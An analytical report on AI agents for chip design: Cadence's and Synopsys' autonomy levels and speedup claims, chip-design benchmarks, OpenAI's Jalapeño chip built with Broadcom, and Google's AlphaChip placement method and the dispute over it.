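Cadence (2026) announced a "fully autonomous" virtual engineer for chip design at the Computex trade show on 1 June 2026. The product is an upgrade of its ChipStack agent and runs on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open language models. Nvidia's Tim Costa praised it in the announcement, less than three months after Dally had called automatic GPU design a long way off. Whether the two statements conflict depends on what "autonomous" means, which Cadence and its rival Synopsys both explain with numbered levels.

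### Two scales with the same numbers

The idea of autonomous design comes from self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automated driving by how much the driver still has to do. A Level 4 car drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within one city, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. Synopsys' chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, compared chip design automation to these levels in a March 2025 keynote, according to Synopsys' *Re-engineering Engineering from Silicon to Systems*. Ziyad Hanna, a vice president at Cadence, made the same comparison, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How AI Will Automate Chip Design*.

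Synopsys defined its own levels for chip design, though, and Cadence presented a different set in May 2025. No standards body wrote either set. The table uses the versions in *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows* (Krishnamoorthy, 2025), an article by a Synopsys executive, and in Digital Engineering's *Cadence Agentic AI Reduces SoC/System Engineering Time* (2025).

| Level | Synopsys | Cadence |
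|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistants write scripts and design files | AI optimises a design's performance, area, cost and schedule |
| 2 | Each agent handles one specialised part of the work | Language models answer questions and write scripts |
| 3 | Many agents coordinate across a workflow | Agents plan, carry out and evaluate tasks that need reasoning |
| 4 | Agents judge their results and change steps, settings or input files to improve them | Connected agents solve problems across several tools |
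| 5 | An engineer enters a specification and gets an entire subsystem | One designer builds an entire system on a chip with minimal intervention |

Cadence and Synopsys number their levels differently. A chatbot that writes scripts is Level 1 for Synopsys and Level 2 for Cadence, and a group of cooperating agents could be Level 3 at one company and Level 4 at the other. The top levels differ most, because a system on a chip combines processors, memory controllers and other blocks on one piece of silicon, and a subsystem is only one part of it. The academic scale by Zang and colleagues ends at L4, where AI runs the whole flow from RTL to GDSII, so "Level 4" has at least three meanings.

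None of these definitions includes a test, such as a minimum design size or a maximum number of human corrections, so each company grades its own products. In October 2025, Krishnamoorthy wrote that Level 1 was "where we are today". Less than five months later, Synopsys demonstrated a Level 4 workflow. Progress was fast in those months, but Krishnamoorthy may also have meant what customers were using, and they had only begun to try the new Level 4 workflow.

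Synopsys still placed Level 5 at an early exploratory stage in March 2026, as Nenni reports in *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering* (2026). Cadence announced its Level 5 agent 11 weeks later. The two companies use different scales, so the announcement does not show that Cadence had overtaken Synopsys.

### What ChipStack does

Cadence bought ChipStack in November 2025 and launched the first version of the agent in February 2026. The June version reads a specification, writes RTL, plans the verification, runs simulations and formal proofs, and debugs the failures. All of this work comes before synthesis. Cadence sells separate agents for the later steps, including InnoStack for layout and final checks and ViraStack for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages. A program called AgentStack coordinates them.

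The main change at Level 5 is that an engineer no longer has to prompt each step. The agent looks at an intermediate result, chooses what to do next and continues until the design meets its goals. It gets its results from Xcelium, Cadence's simulator, and Jasper, its formal verification tool, so it doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether the code works. Nvidia's OpenShell software confines the agent to a sandbox and controls which tools and design data it can access.

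Cadence says that engineers can inspect and guide the agent "as needed" and that their job becomes "supervising outcomes and guiding intent". It doesn't say which decisions a person must approve. Someone at the customer presumably still decides when to freeze the RTL, since the customer pays for new masks if a bug gets through.

If the car scale were applied to chip design, ChipStack would be Level 4, because it works alone only on certain jobs. It also falls short of Cadence's 2025 definition of Level 5, which covered an entire system on a chip. Cadence has either loosened that definition or applied it to a single agent's share of the work.

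Cadence expected to give early-access customers the Level 5 features in the second half of 2026, but it isn't clear whether those customers have them yet. The less autonomous version has been in early access since February.

### Five weeks to less than a day

Cadence's best-known claim is that ChipStack makes RTL validation more than 40 times faster and cuts "a typical five-week verification loop" to less than a day. The two figures are consistent, since five weeks divided by 40 is 21 hours. The comparison seems to be with Nvidia's usual practice, because Cadence first describes how thousands of Nvidia engineers run millions of tests. But Cadence doesn't name a chip or block, or give the number of trials or the number of bugs each method found.

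Cadence writes that each Nvidia engineer "will use" the agents to run hundreds of simulations, so the figure sounds partly like a forecast. But the announcement also says that validation cycles have shrunk to less than a day "in leading-edge deployments", so someone has probably measured a similar result at least once.

A loop is also only one round of testing, finding faults and testing again, and verifying a project takes many rounds.

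An agent can start hundreds of simulations at once, read the results at any hour and launch the next batch immediately, but it can't make a single simulation run faster. The gain therefore depends on having enough computers. Cadence says Nvidia uses billions of hours of computing a year to verify its designs. One billion hours a year would keep about 114,000 processors busy around the clock. A startup with few simulation servers, like Verkor, might gain much less from the same agent.

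Customers' own results are more modest, though they come from the February version. Cadence then claimed productivity gains of up to 10 times for writing designs and tests, planning, debugging and repairs. Its announcement included comments from four early users:

- Altera, which makes FPGAs, said the agent had cut verification effort about tenfold "in some areas". It described an interactive process with an engineer involved.
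- Tenstorrent, which designs AI processors, tried the agent on three important blocks for three months. It reported that formal verification took up to four times less time.
- Qualcomm was still evaluating it and called the early results encouraging.
- Nvidia praised the technology but gave no figure.

Tenstorrent's result is the most informative because it includes a duration and a number of blocks. But "up to" means four times was the best result, and the company did not publish the hours before and after or the results for the other blocks. A more autonomous version could do much better, but a claim of a tenfold improvement over Tenstorrent's best case needs stronger evidence than one sentence about a typical loop.

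### Synopsys: from twofold to fiftyfold

The Level 4 workflow that Synopsys (2026) showed on 11 March has a similar scope. Its agents turn a specification into RTL, scan the code for common mistakes, write a testbench for each unit and run verification repeatedly until the design meets its targets. Synopsys says this work normally takes a team four to six months on a large system on a chip. It reported that customers' productivity had doubled, with gains of up to five times in selected cases.

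Synopsys does not define productivity here. If it means elapsed time, a doubling would cut the work to two or three months, and a fivefold gain would cut it to roughly four or five weeks. It could also mean the same team produces twice as much in the same time. On its product page, Synopsys gives a more cautious figure, with a usual gain of "up to" twofold. It also says there that people review the work at checkpoints, although engineers no longer have to write code.

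Synopsys demonstrated a "fully autonomous" verification agent at the Design Automation Conference on 26 July and claimed a much larger gain. A main agent divides the verification goals into tasks for specialised agents, which write the test plan, raise coverage and trace failures to their causes. Synopsys says this produces validated RTL up to 50 times faster and improves coverage by a further 20 percent. In a footnote, it says the comparison is with "traditional verification workflows not powered by AgentEngineer technology". AgentEngineer is its name for these agents.

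That baseline could describe almost any team. Synopsys also writes that the agent compresses weeks of manual labour into hours of execution, which may compare people's working hours with a computer's running time. Suppose a job takes one engineer three weeks. A 50-fold gain would cut it to about two and a half hours if the baseline is 120 working hours, or to about ten hours if the baseline is three calendar weeks, nights and weekends included. Either result would be impressive, but the second is about four times as long as the first.

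The coverage figure is also ambiguous, since a 20 percent improvement on 75 percent coverage could mean 90 percent or 95 percent. Coverage also depends partly on which situations the test plan lists. Here the agent writes the plan, so if the agent overlooks a situation, it may neither test that situation nor count it as missing.

One day later, Synopsys announced another "fully autonomous" workflow, developed with Microsoft, for debugging. In early evaluations it cut debugging time by 25 to 40 percent, which makes debugging between 1.3 and 1.7 times as fast. A 50-fold speedup would require a 98 percent cut.

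The two results are hard to reconcile if they describe the same kind of work, because the 50-fold claim covers a process that includes debugging. If debugging takes 47 percent of verification time, as in one older estimate, cutting it by 40 percent would make verification at most about 3.5 times faster, even if everything else took no time. The 50-fold result probably comes from an easier design, a different debugging method or a narrower definition of the task. The 40 percent figure is a more believable guide to ordinary projects, partly because Synopsys had less reason to choose it for a headline.

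AMD was evaluating the Microsoft workflows for its next products. Alex Starr, a senior AMD engineer, described them in the same announcement as "AI-assisted design workflows that augment human ingenuity", which is a long way from full autonomy.

### Autopilot

On 28 September Synopsys announced a product line that brings these agents together, in a release reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. The AgentEngineer agents now cover verification, layout, analog design, manufacturing and physical simulation. They run on the Autopilot platform, which coordinates them, keeps a lasting memory of the project and controls access to a customer's designs. Customers can also plug in their own agents and language models. Downing reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026)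 that Synopsys has seven specialised agents and planned a general release by the end of 2026.

The name is a bold choice, because Krishnamoorthy had written a year earlier that "autopilot" would really start to apply only at Level 5. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* describes the verification agent as working from the specification through to complete coverage. These are much the same jobs that the Level 4 workflow of March does. Customers can also set checkpoints in these workflows, according to *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer*, a late-November summary by Design & Reuse. A company could have the agent stop for approval after the test plan or let it continue until it finished.

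The September announcement included the 50-fold figure again, now for "verification closure", alongside a productivity gain of 30 percent. The two figures probably come from different customers or tasks. A manager planning a project would need to know which applied, since a 30 percent gain might save a few weeks, while a 50-fold gain would change how many people the company hires.

Two days after launching Autopilot, Synopsys announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI on a chip design model, GPT-Synopsys. Better models could improve all these agents quickly, so the customer results from early 2026 may already understate what the products can do.

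### Siemens

Siemens launched a similar product, the Fuse EDA AI Agent, in March 2026 at GTC, the same conference where Dally spoke. According to Siemens (2026), the system coordinates work across RTL generation, verification, analog design, place and route, final layout checks and circuit boards. These steps use dozens of specialised programs, often from several vendors and with different data formats. Siemens regards coordinating these programs as the central difficulty.

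In July Siemens added agents that verify their own work. Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, wrote in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026) that all three companies had moved from assisting with tasks to autonomy over long periods, and had built their agents on Nvidia's software.

### Can Nvidia and Dally both be right?

Nvidia supplies the models and the sandbox for these products, uses the agents on its own chips, and benefits when other companies run them, since most will do so on Nvidia's GPUs. Tenstorrent, an exception, ran ChipStack on its own hardware. Costa's endorsement of Cadence is therefore partly marketing. He was also careful to say "governed autonomy", and he talked about verification without promising a finished chip.

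The two positions seem compatible, because ChipStack does certain jobs, while Dally was talking about designing a whole GPU. According to the product descriptions, ChipStack starts with a specification and ends with checked RTL. Dally wanted to go from a one-line request to a finished design, with the AI deciding how much memory the GPU needs and which programs it should run fastest. The phrase "virtual engineer" also fits this reading, because Nvidia employs thousands of engineers to verify its chips, and none of them could design a GPU alone.

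ChipStack also addresses verification, the one obstacle that Dally named. One would expect a company that agreed with him to buy an agent like this, which is supposed to shorten verification.

This reading has two weaknesses. The first is Cadence's use of the label "Level 5". If that still means that one designer can produce an entire system on a chip with minimal intervention, then Cadence was announcing something close to what Dally had called distant, and at least one of them was wrong. But the details of the announcement describe a narrower product, so they are a more reliable guide than the label.

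The other weakness has grown since June. "Certain jobs" described a single front-end agent well, but by September Synopsys was offering agents for most steps from specification to manufacturing, and Cadence and Siemens had comparable ranges. These products now differ from Dally's automatic GPU less in which steps they cover than in who makes the decisions between steps. When the layout agent can't meet the clock speed, for example, someone has to choose between a slower chip, a larger one and a new architecture. AgentStack and Autopilot could pass that problem to another agent, but neither company has described a commercial chip on which agents made all these decisions without an engineer.

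Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sounds more enthusiastic than Dally. Krishnamoorthy quotes Huang as looking forward to renting "a million AI chip designer agents" from Synopsys to design a new chip. Huang gave no date either, so he and Dally may want the same thing and differ only in how they talk about it.

If ChipStack does make verification 40 times faster on whole GPUs, the only obstacle Dally named would mostly be gone, and he would need another reason for his forecast. The whole project would still speed up by far less than 40 times.

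## How do AI agents score on chip design tests?

AI agents solve nearly all the problems in some chip design tests and score below 20 percent in others. These tests, called benchmarks, give every agent the same tasks and score results the same way, so the scores are easier to compare than the speedups that Cadence and Synopsys advertise.

### VerilogEval

Nvidia's VerilogEval consists of 156 short coding problems. Each describes a small circuit, and the AI has to write the Verilog for it. An answer passes if the code compiles and behaves correctly in simulation. A problem might ask for one column of a ripple-carry adder, which has only eight possible inputs and needs only one line of Verilog.

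VerilogEval was nearly solved by January 2025, when ChipAgents (2025) announced that its agent had got 152 of the 156 problems right, or 97.4 percent. The company's slides, *Accelerating Design Verification with AI Agents*, list 149 for MAGE, an agent from the University of California, San Diego, and 147 for Nvidia's VerilogCoder. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model working without an agent's tools, solved 113. Only five problems separated the three agents, too few to show much about which was best.

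Scores fell again on harder coding problems. *ChipBench* (2026) includes 44 Verilog tasks with more complex structures. Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 31 percent on them in January 2026.

### CVDP and the ACE-RTL agent

CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) is closer to an engineer's daily work. Nvidia's 2026 results cover nine kinds of task. In five, the AI writes, completes, modifies, combines or improves RTL. Three concern verification (test inputs, checking code and assertions), and the last is fixing bugs.

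A bug-fixing task might involve a block that sends data to another block and must hold each value until the receiver accepts it. The faulty code drops the value after one clock cycle, so it loses data only when the receiver isn't ready immediately. The AI has to find and fix the bug without breaking anything else, and tests then check whether the fix works.

Nvidia says its ACE-RTL agent handles such tasks in a loop. A component called the generator writes or edits the RTL, and a simulator or another tool checks it. The reflector analyzes the failures for likely causes and suggests a fix. The coordinator then chooses which parts of the history to give the generator for its next attempt, so that the generator doesn't keep making the same mistake. In the example, the generator might first hold the value for two cycles instead of one. The design would still lose data in simulation when the receiver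 took three cycles, and the reflector could suggest waiting for the receiver's signal instead of counting cycles.

Nvidia tested the loop with its own Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Chinese models. All three are open models, which anyone can download.

| Model | Alone | With ACE-RTL | Average over nine kinds of task, with ACE-RTL | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 65.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 6,629 |
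| Kimi K2.6 | 68.6% | 97.1% | 95.2% | 22,579 |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.0% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 9,156 |

The loop made more difference than the choice of model. The best and worst models were almost 25 percentage points apart on their own, but fewer than six apart with ACE-RTL. The score of 100 percent covers only part of the benchmark, and Nemotron averaged 97.1 percent over all nine kinds of task. That part may contain just 35 problems, because five of the six percentages in the first two columns are whole multiples of one thirty-fifth. If so, Nemotron's lead over Kimi is a single problem.

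Nvidia doesn't say whether the simulations inside the loop use the same tests that decide the final score. If they do, the agent can see how its answer fails before submitting it. An engineer designing a new block has no ready-made tests like these.

Nvidia also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on similar work. It collected good RTL from public sources and had language models write matching specifications. It then added mistakes to some of the code, such as badly timed signals, for the model to repair. Nvidia screened this material to keep benchmark problems out, but practice on the same kinds of task could still raise the model's CVDP score more than its ability on unfamiliar jobs. On the other hand, Nvidia's comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, which might score higher.

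### Build-a-Chip-Bench

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents released Build-a-Chip-Bench, a much harder benchmark. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. William Wang, ChipAgents' chief executive, said the benchmark is harder than existing ones because it covers the complete design process, according to *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a summary of that report by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

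*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a paper about another benchmark, classifies Build-a-Chip-Bench as "workload-to-GDS design". A workload is the computing job that a chip has to do, so the agent presumably has to work out a suitable circuit before it writes any RTL. If the job were to blur camera images, the agent would decide how many pixels to process at once and where to store the rows it still needs. It would then write and test the RTL and turn it into a layout that meets its timing limit. In a typical CVDP task, someone has already made the first two decisions, and the work ends long before layout.

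A score of 16.6 percent means that the agent completed about one in six designs, or possibly fewer if the benchmark gives partial credit for unfinished ones.

ChipAgents sells a competing product, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company is developing a specialised chip design model with Nvidia. Wang declined to say whether Nvidia is an investor. The score may be accurate, but ChipAgents stands to gain if agents built on general models look weak at chip design and its own agents later do well. Scores from an organisation with nothing to sell would be more convincing. In July, the Silicon Integration Initiative, an industry body, launched a public leaderboard for chip design tasks. *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026) describes it as fully open source.

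### Why the same model can score 97 percent and zero

Kimi K2.6 scored 97.1 percent on Nvidia's RTL tasks but produced no acceptable layouts in 120 attempts at AnalogLayoutWorld. GLM 5.2 scored 94.3 percent on the RTL tasks and zero on AnalogLayoutWorld.

AnalogLayoutWorld has 40 tasks, and each agent tries every task three times. The agent receives a list of an analog circuit's transistors and connections and has three hours to draw a layout. It writes its own scripts for four programs, which draw the layout, check it, estimate the electrical effects of the wires and simulate the result. These are results for five of the models:

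| Model | Obeys the layout rules | Matches the circuit | Passes every simulation | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% |

Scores differ between benchmarks partly because some are graded more strictly than others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would score 99.2 percent if its layouts only had to follow the layout rules, but it scores 70.8 percent when they have to meet every requirement. Many of its rejected layouts worked in simulation but had an unsuitable shape, such as one too long and narrow to fit well beside other circuits. Across all 13 combinations of model and agent software, 91.1 percent of attempts produced a layout file and 21.3 percent produced an acceptable layout.

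Errors also add up over a long task, as they do across the partitions of a GPU. Suppose an agent gets each step of a project right 97.1 percent of the time, which is Nemotron's average on CVDP. If the project has 61 steps and any mistake ruins it, the agent will finish about 16.6 percent of such projects. Real agents catch and repair many of their errors, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that equally capable agents could produce the two scores.

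In *DVBench* (2026), agents must build a complete verification environment for each of 95 tasks. Failures often start with an incomplete list of features to test or a poor test plan, and these early gaps carry over into everything that follows. CVDP has separate tasks for test inputs, checking code and assertions, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

The circuits vary widely in size. One column of an adder needs about five logic gates. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment with a circuit's pins and then have to rebuild the circuit, which can have from 3,700 to 619,200 cells. The largest is a version of Vortex, an open-source GPU for general computing, but it is still smaller than a single partition of a large commercial GPU.

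ChiProgramBench also uses hidden tests, including 163 for Vortex. A design that passes all of an agent's own tests may still fail the hidden ones because the agent never tried some combination of inputs, so the hidden tests measure how well an agent chooses what to check.

Professional design tools also make the work harder. ACE-RTL can make progress with little more than a simulator, but an agent that must produce a layout also needs tools for synthesis, place and route, and timing analysis, and must keep their files consistent. Tools also limit what benchmarks can include. ChiProgramBench includes only part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator, because the full design is too large for open-source tools to verify.

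### Tests of the complete flow

At least one benchmark besides Build-a-Chip-Bench covers the whole process from specification to layout. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks. For each digital task, the agent chooses the circuit's internal structure, writes the design and produces the layout. Separate programs then test the circuit's behaviour, check the layout and measure timing and power, including the effects of the layout's wiring.

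Of the final designs the agents submitted, 25.0 percent of the digital and 35.2 percent of the analog designs met the requirements. The total of 396 runs is consistent with each agent attempting each task twice, which would mean 72 successes in 288 digital runs and 38 in 108 analog runs.

The agents had trouble predicting how a choice at one stage would affect another stage. They also lost working versions while trying to improve them, and sometimes failed to repair a fault after finding its cause. A human designer would normally keep a copy of a working version, and having the agents do the same might prevent some of these losses without a more capable model.

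Wong's efficiency measure penalises such losses. It averages the best verified quality so far over the computing work in a run, then reduces that average according to how many saved versions failed their checks. If two agents both reach a quality of 0.8, one after a fifth of the work and the other after four fifths, and neither had a valid design before that, their averages are 0.64 and 0.16. Assuming the measure multiplies the average by the share of saved versions that passed, the faster agent's score would drop to 0.32 if half of its versions had failed.

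Other tests start later in the design process. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the flow from RTL onward, and the flow tasks in *OpenLayout* (2026) begin with a netlist, so an agent could do well on both without being able to design a circuit.

VerCore, the small processor that Verkor's agent designed, shows that an agent can complete the whole design flow at least once. IC-Atlas estimates that agents attempting the flow for digital designs fail three times in four.

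### How fast could the scores rise?

A score of 16.6 percent is good evidence that even the best agent tested could not do this kind of work reliably on its own in October 2026, but we can't infer much from it about how long that will last. Benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tests, and they have a reason to choose difficult tasks, because a test that every agent passes can't rank the agents. The same agent might have scored 50 percent on easier tasks.

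Scores on long tasks can also rise suddenly, because an improvement that would be barely noticeable on CVDP could greatly raise scores on a test of the complete flow. In the example with 61 steps, raising the success rate per step from 97.1 to 99 percent would raise the share of finished projects from about 17 to 54 percent. At 99.5 percent per step, the share would be about 74 percent.

Scores on AnalogLayoutWorld have already jumped this way between model versions. GLM-5.2 had no layouts accepted, while its successor GLM-5.3 had 35 percent accepted, and Kimi rose from zero to 20 percent between K2.6 and K3. Some weaker agents used much of their three hours even on small circuits, which left little time for repairs on larger ones, so faster models or a longer limit could raise their scores further. Novara, a specialised agent entered by the benchmark's creator, Nova-Silicon, had 72.5 percent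 of its layouts accepted. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, came within two percentage points of it.

The jumps don't guarantee similar gains on Build-a-Chip-Bench. AnalogLayoutWorld starts with a circuit that experts have already designed and simulated, so its agents get quick and fairly complete feedback on whether the layout is right. An agent that chooses its own architecture may wait days to learn whether it chose well.

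## How much of a commercial chip has AI designed?

AI has improved particular circuits and layouts in several commercial chips, but engineers have run the projects. A recent example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The two companies believe no advanced, high-performance ASIC has been developed faster. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, so it was already designed when Dally made his remark.

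### When the nine months began

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by OpenAI's engineers, counts the nine months from the first RTL, which puts the start at about February 2025. The architecture concept dates from late 2024, so the nine months exclude much of the work of deciding what kind of chip to build.

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) start counting earlier, from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. They put the time to tape-out at about 16 months, which they still call extremely fast.

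The length of the project also depends on which end point is used. One summary line in the June announcement says "from design to production in nine months", but tape-out comes before production. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, about 30 months after the first hiring, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the volume late in 2027. Verkor estimated 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, though that may not cover the same stages.

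Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half. If that refers to the nine months, the same work would normally take 18. The total time from hiring to first use would then have fallen from 39 months to 30, or by 23 percent.

### What OpenAI's models did

In June, OpenAI gave three reasons for the speed of development: its software and hardware teams worked closely together, Broadcom contributed its expertise, and OpenAI's models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gave AI more of the credit, saying it enabled the nine-month schedule by exploring ways to build the circuits and by shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Neither account estimates how long the work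 would have taken without AI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports. Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

The most specific results are for arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI said that AI reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10 percent and of the SIMD units by 8 percent. The matrix engine does most of a language model's multiplications, and the SIMD units apply one instruction to many numbers at once. ServeTheHome mentions a 56 percent improvement over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, but does not specify whether the gain was in power, speed or area.

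Brockman said on OpenAI's podcast that the team's method was to take components that people had already optimised and "just pour compute into it", according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks.

This is close to what Nvidia did with PrefixRL. A small multiplier is similarly easy to check because two 16-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, few enough for a computer to test them all.

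Shrinking an arithmetic unit also shrinks the whole chip by a smaller percentage. If the matrix engines took up 30 percent of the main die, making them 10 percent smaller would free about 3 percent of the die. Even a small saving is useful on Jalapeño, because its compute die is about as large as a lithography machine can print. OpenAI says the savings let it add more computing power on schedule.

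AI's effect on the rest of the schedule is harder to judge. OpenAI's engineers started without a complete specification and repeatedly simulated the chip's workloads, changed the RTL, measured the result and verified it. ServeTheHome reports that they made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, when most teams try hard to avoid them.

Some of this flexibility probably came from XLS, an open-source toolkit that began at Google. Engineers describe a circuit in a language closer to ordinary software, and a compiler turns it into Verilog. If they change a multiplier from three pipeline stages to four, the compiler can redistribute the logic, which an engineer would otherwise do by hand. XLS is conventional software, so a team could benefit from it without AI.

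### How many people, and how much of Broadcom's work?

TBPN Digest (2025), a news summary published two months before tape-out, gives the only available figure for the size of OpenAI's team, about 40 engineers. Forty people working for 16 months would amount to about 53 person-years, less than 2 percent of the 3,000 that Dally reportedly gave for a GPU.

That difference shouldn't be credited to AI. The count of 40 engineers leaves out staff at Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation, and at Celestica, which helped with boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Jalapeño is also meant only for running models, while Nvidia's GPUs must train them as well and support a huge amount of existing software.

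TBPN Digest says that Broadcom would also provide intellectual property, which in this industry usually means ready-made circuit blocks. Tom's Hardware speculated that the layout resembled Broadcom's existing designs. Neither company has published the share of reused circuitry. Reused circuitry is most likely to be in the separate piece of silicon that holds Jalapeño's high-speed links to other chips, since connectivity is Broadcom's speciality. Reuse would have saved design and verification time without the use of AI.

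### Does the chip work?

By June, engineering samples of Jalapeño were running language models in OpenAI's laboratory at the intended frequency and power. Shan and colleagues visited and watched the chip run a public benchmark and the video game *Doom*.

In OpenAI's tests on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, but in their comparison Jalapeño also had higher output per megawatt than Rubin. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests didn't cover the long, many-step conversations that agents produce. Even so, the short schedule clearly didn't produce a poor chip.

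Jalapeño's nine months did not produce a final chip, and they don't include the revised version, B0, which was already at the factory by August. B0 had roughly 25 percent better performance per watt than the first silicon. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production at the time. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

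AI seems to have worked more independently after the chip came back from the factory. Each new language model needs kernels, small programs tuned to the hardware. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models outside the original plan running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert-written ones. Shan and colleagues say Codex could write efficient kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Mistakes in kernels are easier to fix than mistakes in circuits, though, because a kernel can be rewritten the same afternoon.

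### AMD's next GPU

OpenAI has since applied its models to other companies' chips. In a post on 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its work with AMD and the improvements to Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the collaboration also helped AMD's processors and "allegedly" condensed a year of chip development into less than five months.

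This case is closer to Dally's subject than Jalapeño is, because the product is a flagship GPU. Doing a year's work in under five months would be at least 2.4 times as fast. But PPA covers power, performance and area, and the single figure of 14 percent doesn't show how much each improved. A 14 percent gain would also matter much more across a whole GPU than in a few of its blocks. In either case, AMD already had a design to improve, whereas Dally wanted to begin with a one-line request.

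The same post covers two experiments with RISC-V processor cores, which were tests of the ability of OpenAI's models rather than products. In one, the models improved existing cores. The other was to design a core from a specification, much as Verkor's agent did with VerCore.

### A model trained to use Synopsys' tools

GPT-Synopsys, the chip design model that OpenAI and Synopsys are developing, is meant to operate existing EDA software at an expert level. Synopsys says the agreement makes the companies "preferred partners". 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI gets a licence to Synopsys' tools and that the two companies will share revenue.

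An engineer would set a design goal and could leave most of the steps after that to an agent, which would run the tools, read the results, make changes and try again. 杨 writes that the agents produce a verified result for engineers to review.

The partnership began ten months after Jalapeño's tape-out, so it can't explain that chip's schedule. It could matter more for OpenAI's second generation, which was already deep in development in August.

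### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google has used AI in commercial chips for longer. AlphaChip, the system Dean cited on stage, arranges macros (large blocks such as memories) inside one section of a chip. The position of each macro affects the length of thousands of wires, and experienced engineers can spend weeks or months on one section.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. The program divides the section into a grid and places the macros one at a time, largest first. A neural network chooses a square for each macro based on the list of connections, the positions of the macros already placed and a mask of the squares still available. When all the macros are in place, a conventional algorithm adds the standard cells in clusters.

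The program receives its reward only then, as a combination of estimates of total wire length, congestion and density. Suppose an arithmetic unit reads from two memories. Putting both beside it shortens the wires but may crowd too many of them into one channel. Moving one memory away relieves the crowding but lengthens that memory's wires. By arranging many such sections, the network learns which compromises tend to score well.

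The score has to be an estimate because running complete place and route thousands of times would take far too long. Google also trained the network on earlier sections before giving it a new one. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, the network could then produce a layout that matched or beat human work on the main measures in under six hours.

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said in September 2024 that every generation of its TPU (tensor processing unit, Google's AI processor) since 2020 had used AlphaChip layouts. Its use grew over three of them:

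| TPU | Sections arranged by AlphaChip | Wire length saved compared with Google's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2% |

Google also used AlphaChip for its Axion processors, and the phone-chip maker MediaTek adapted it for its own designs. These are manufactured products, so AlphaChip has a stronger record than most AI design tools. But people had already decided what each section should do and written its RTL. Google has not published how much sooner any TPU was finished because of AlphaChip.

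### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers have argued for years about whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's results. Google had released only part of its code, so they rebuilt missing pieces themselves. In their tests, simulated annealing, the search method that NVCell uses to place transistors, generally did better than Google's program and needed less computation. Cadence's commercial software also produced better layouts than Google's program.

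They also objected to the program's starting point. Google's code used initial positions from a commercial design tool to group the standard cells, and in their tests, removing that information made the results worse. The commercial tool might therefore account for some of the program's performance.

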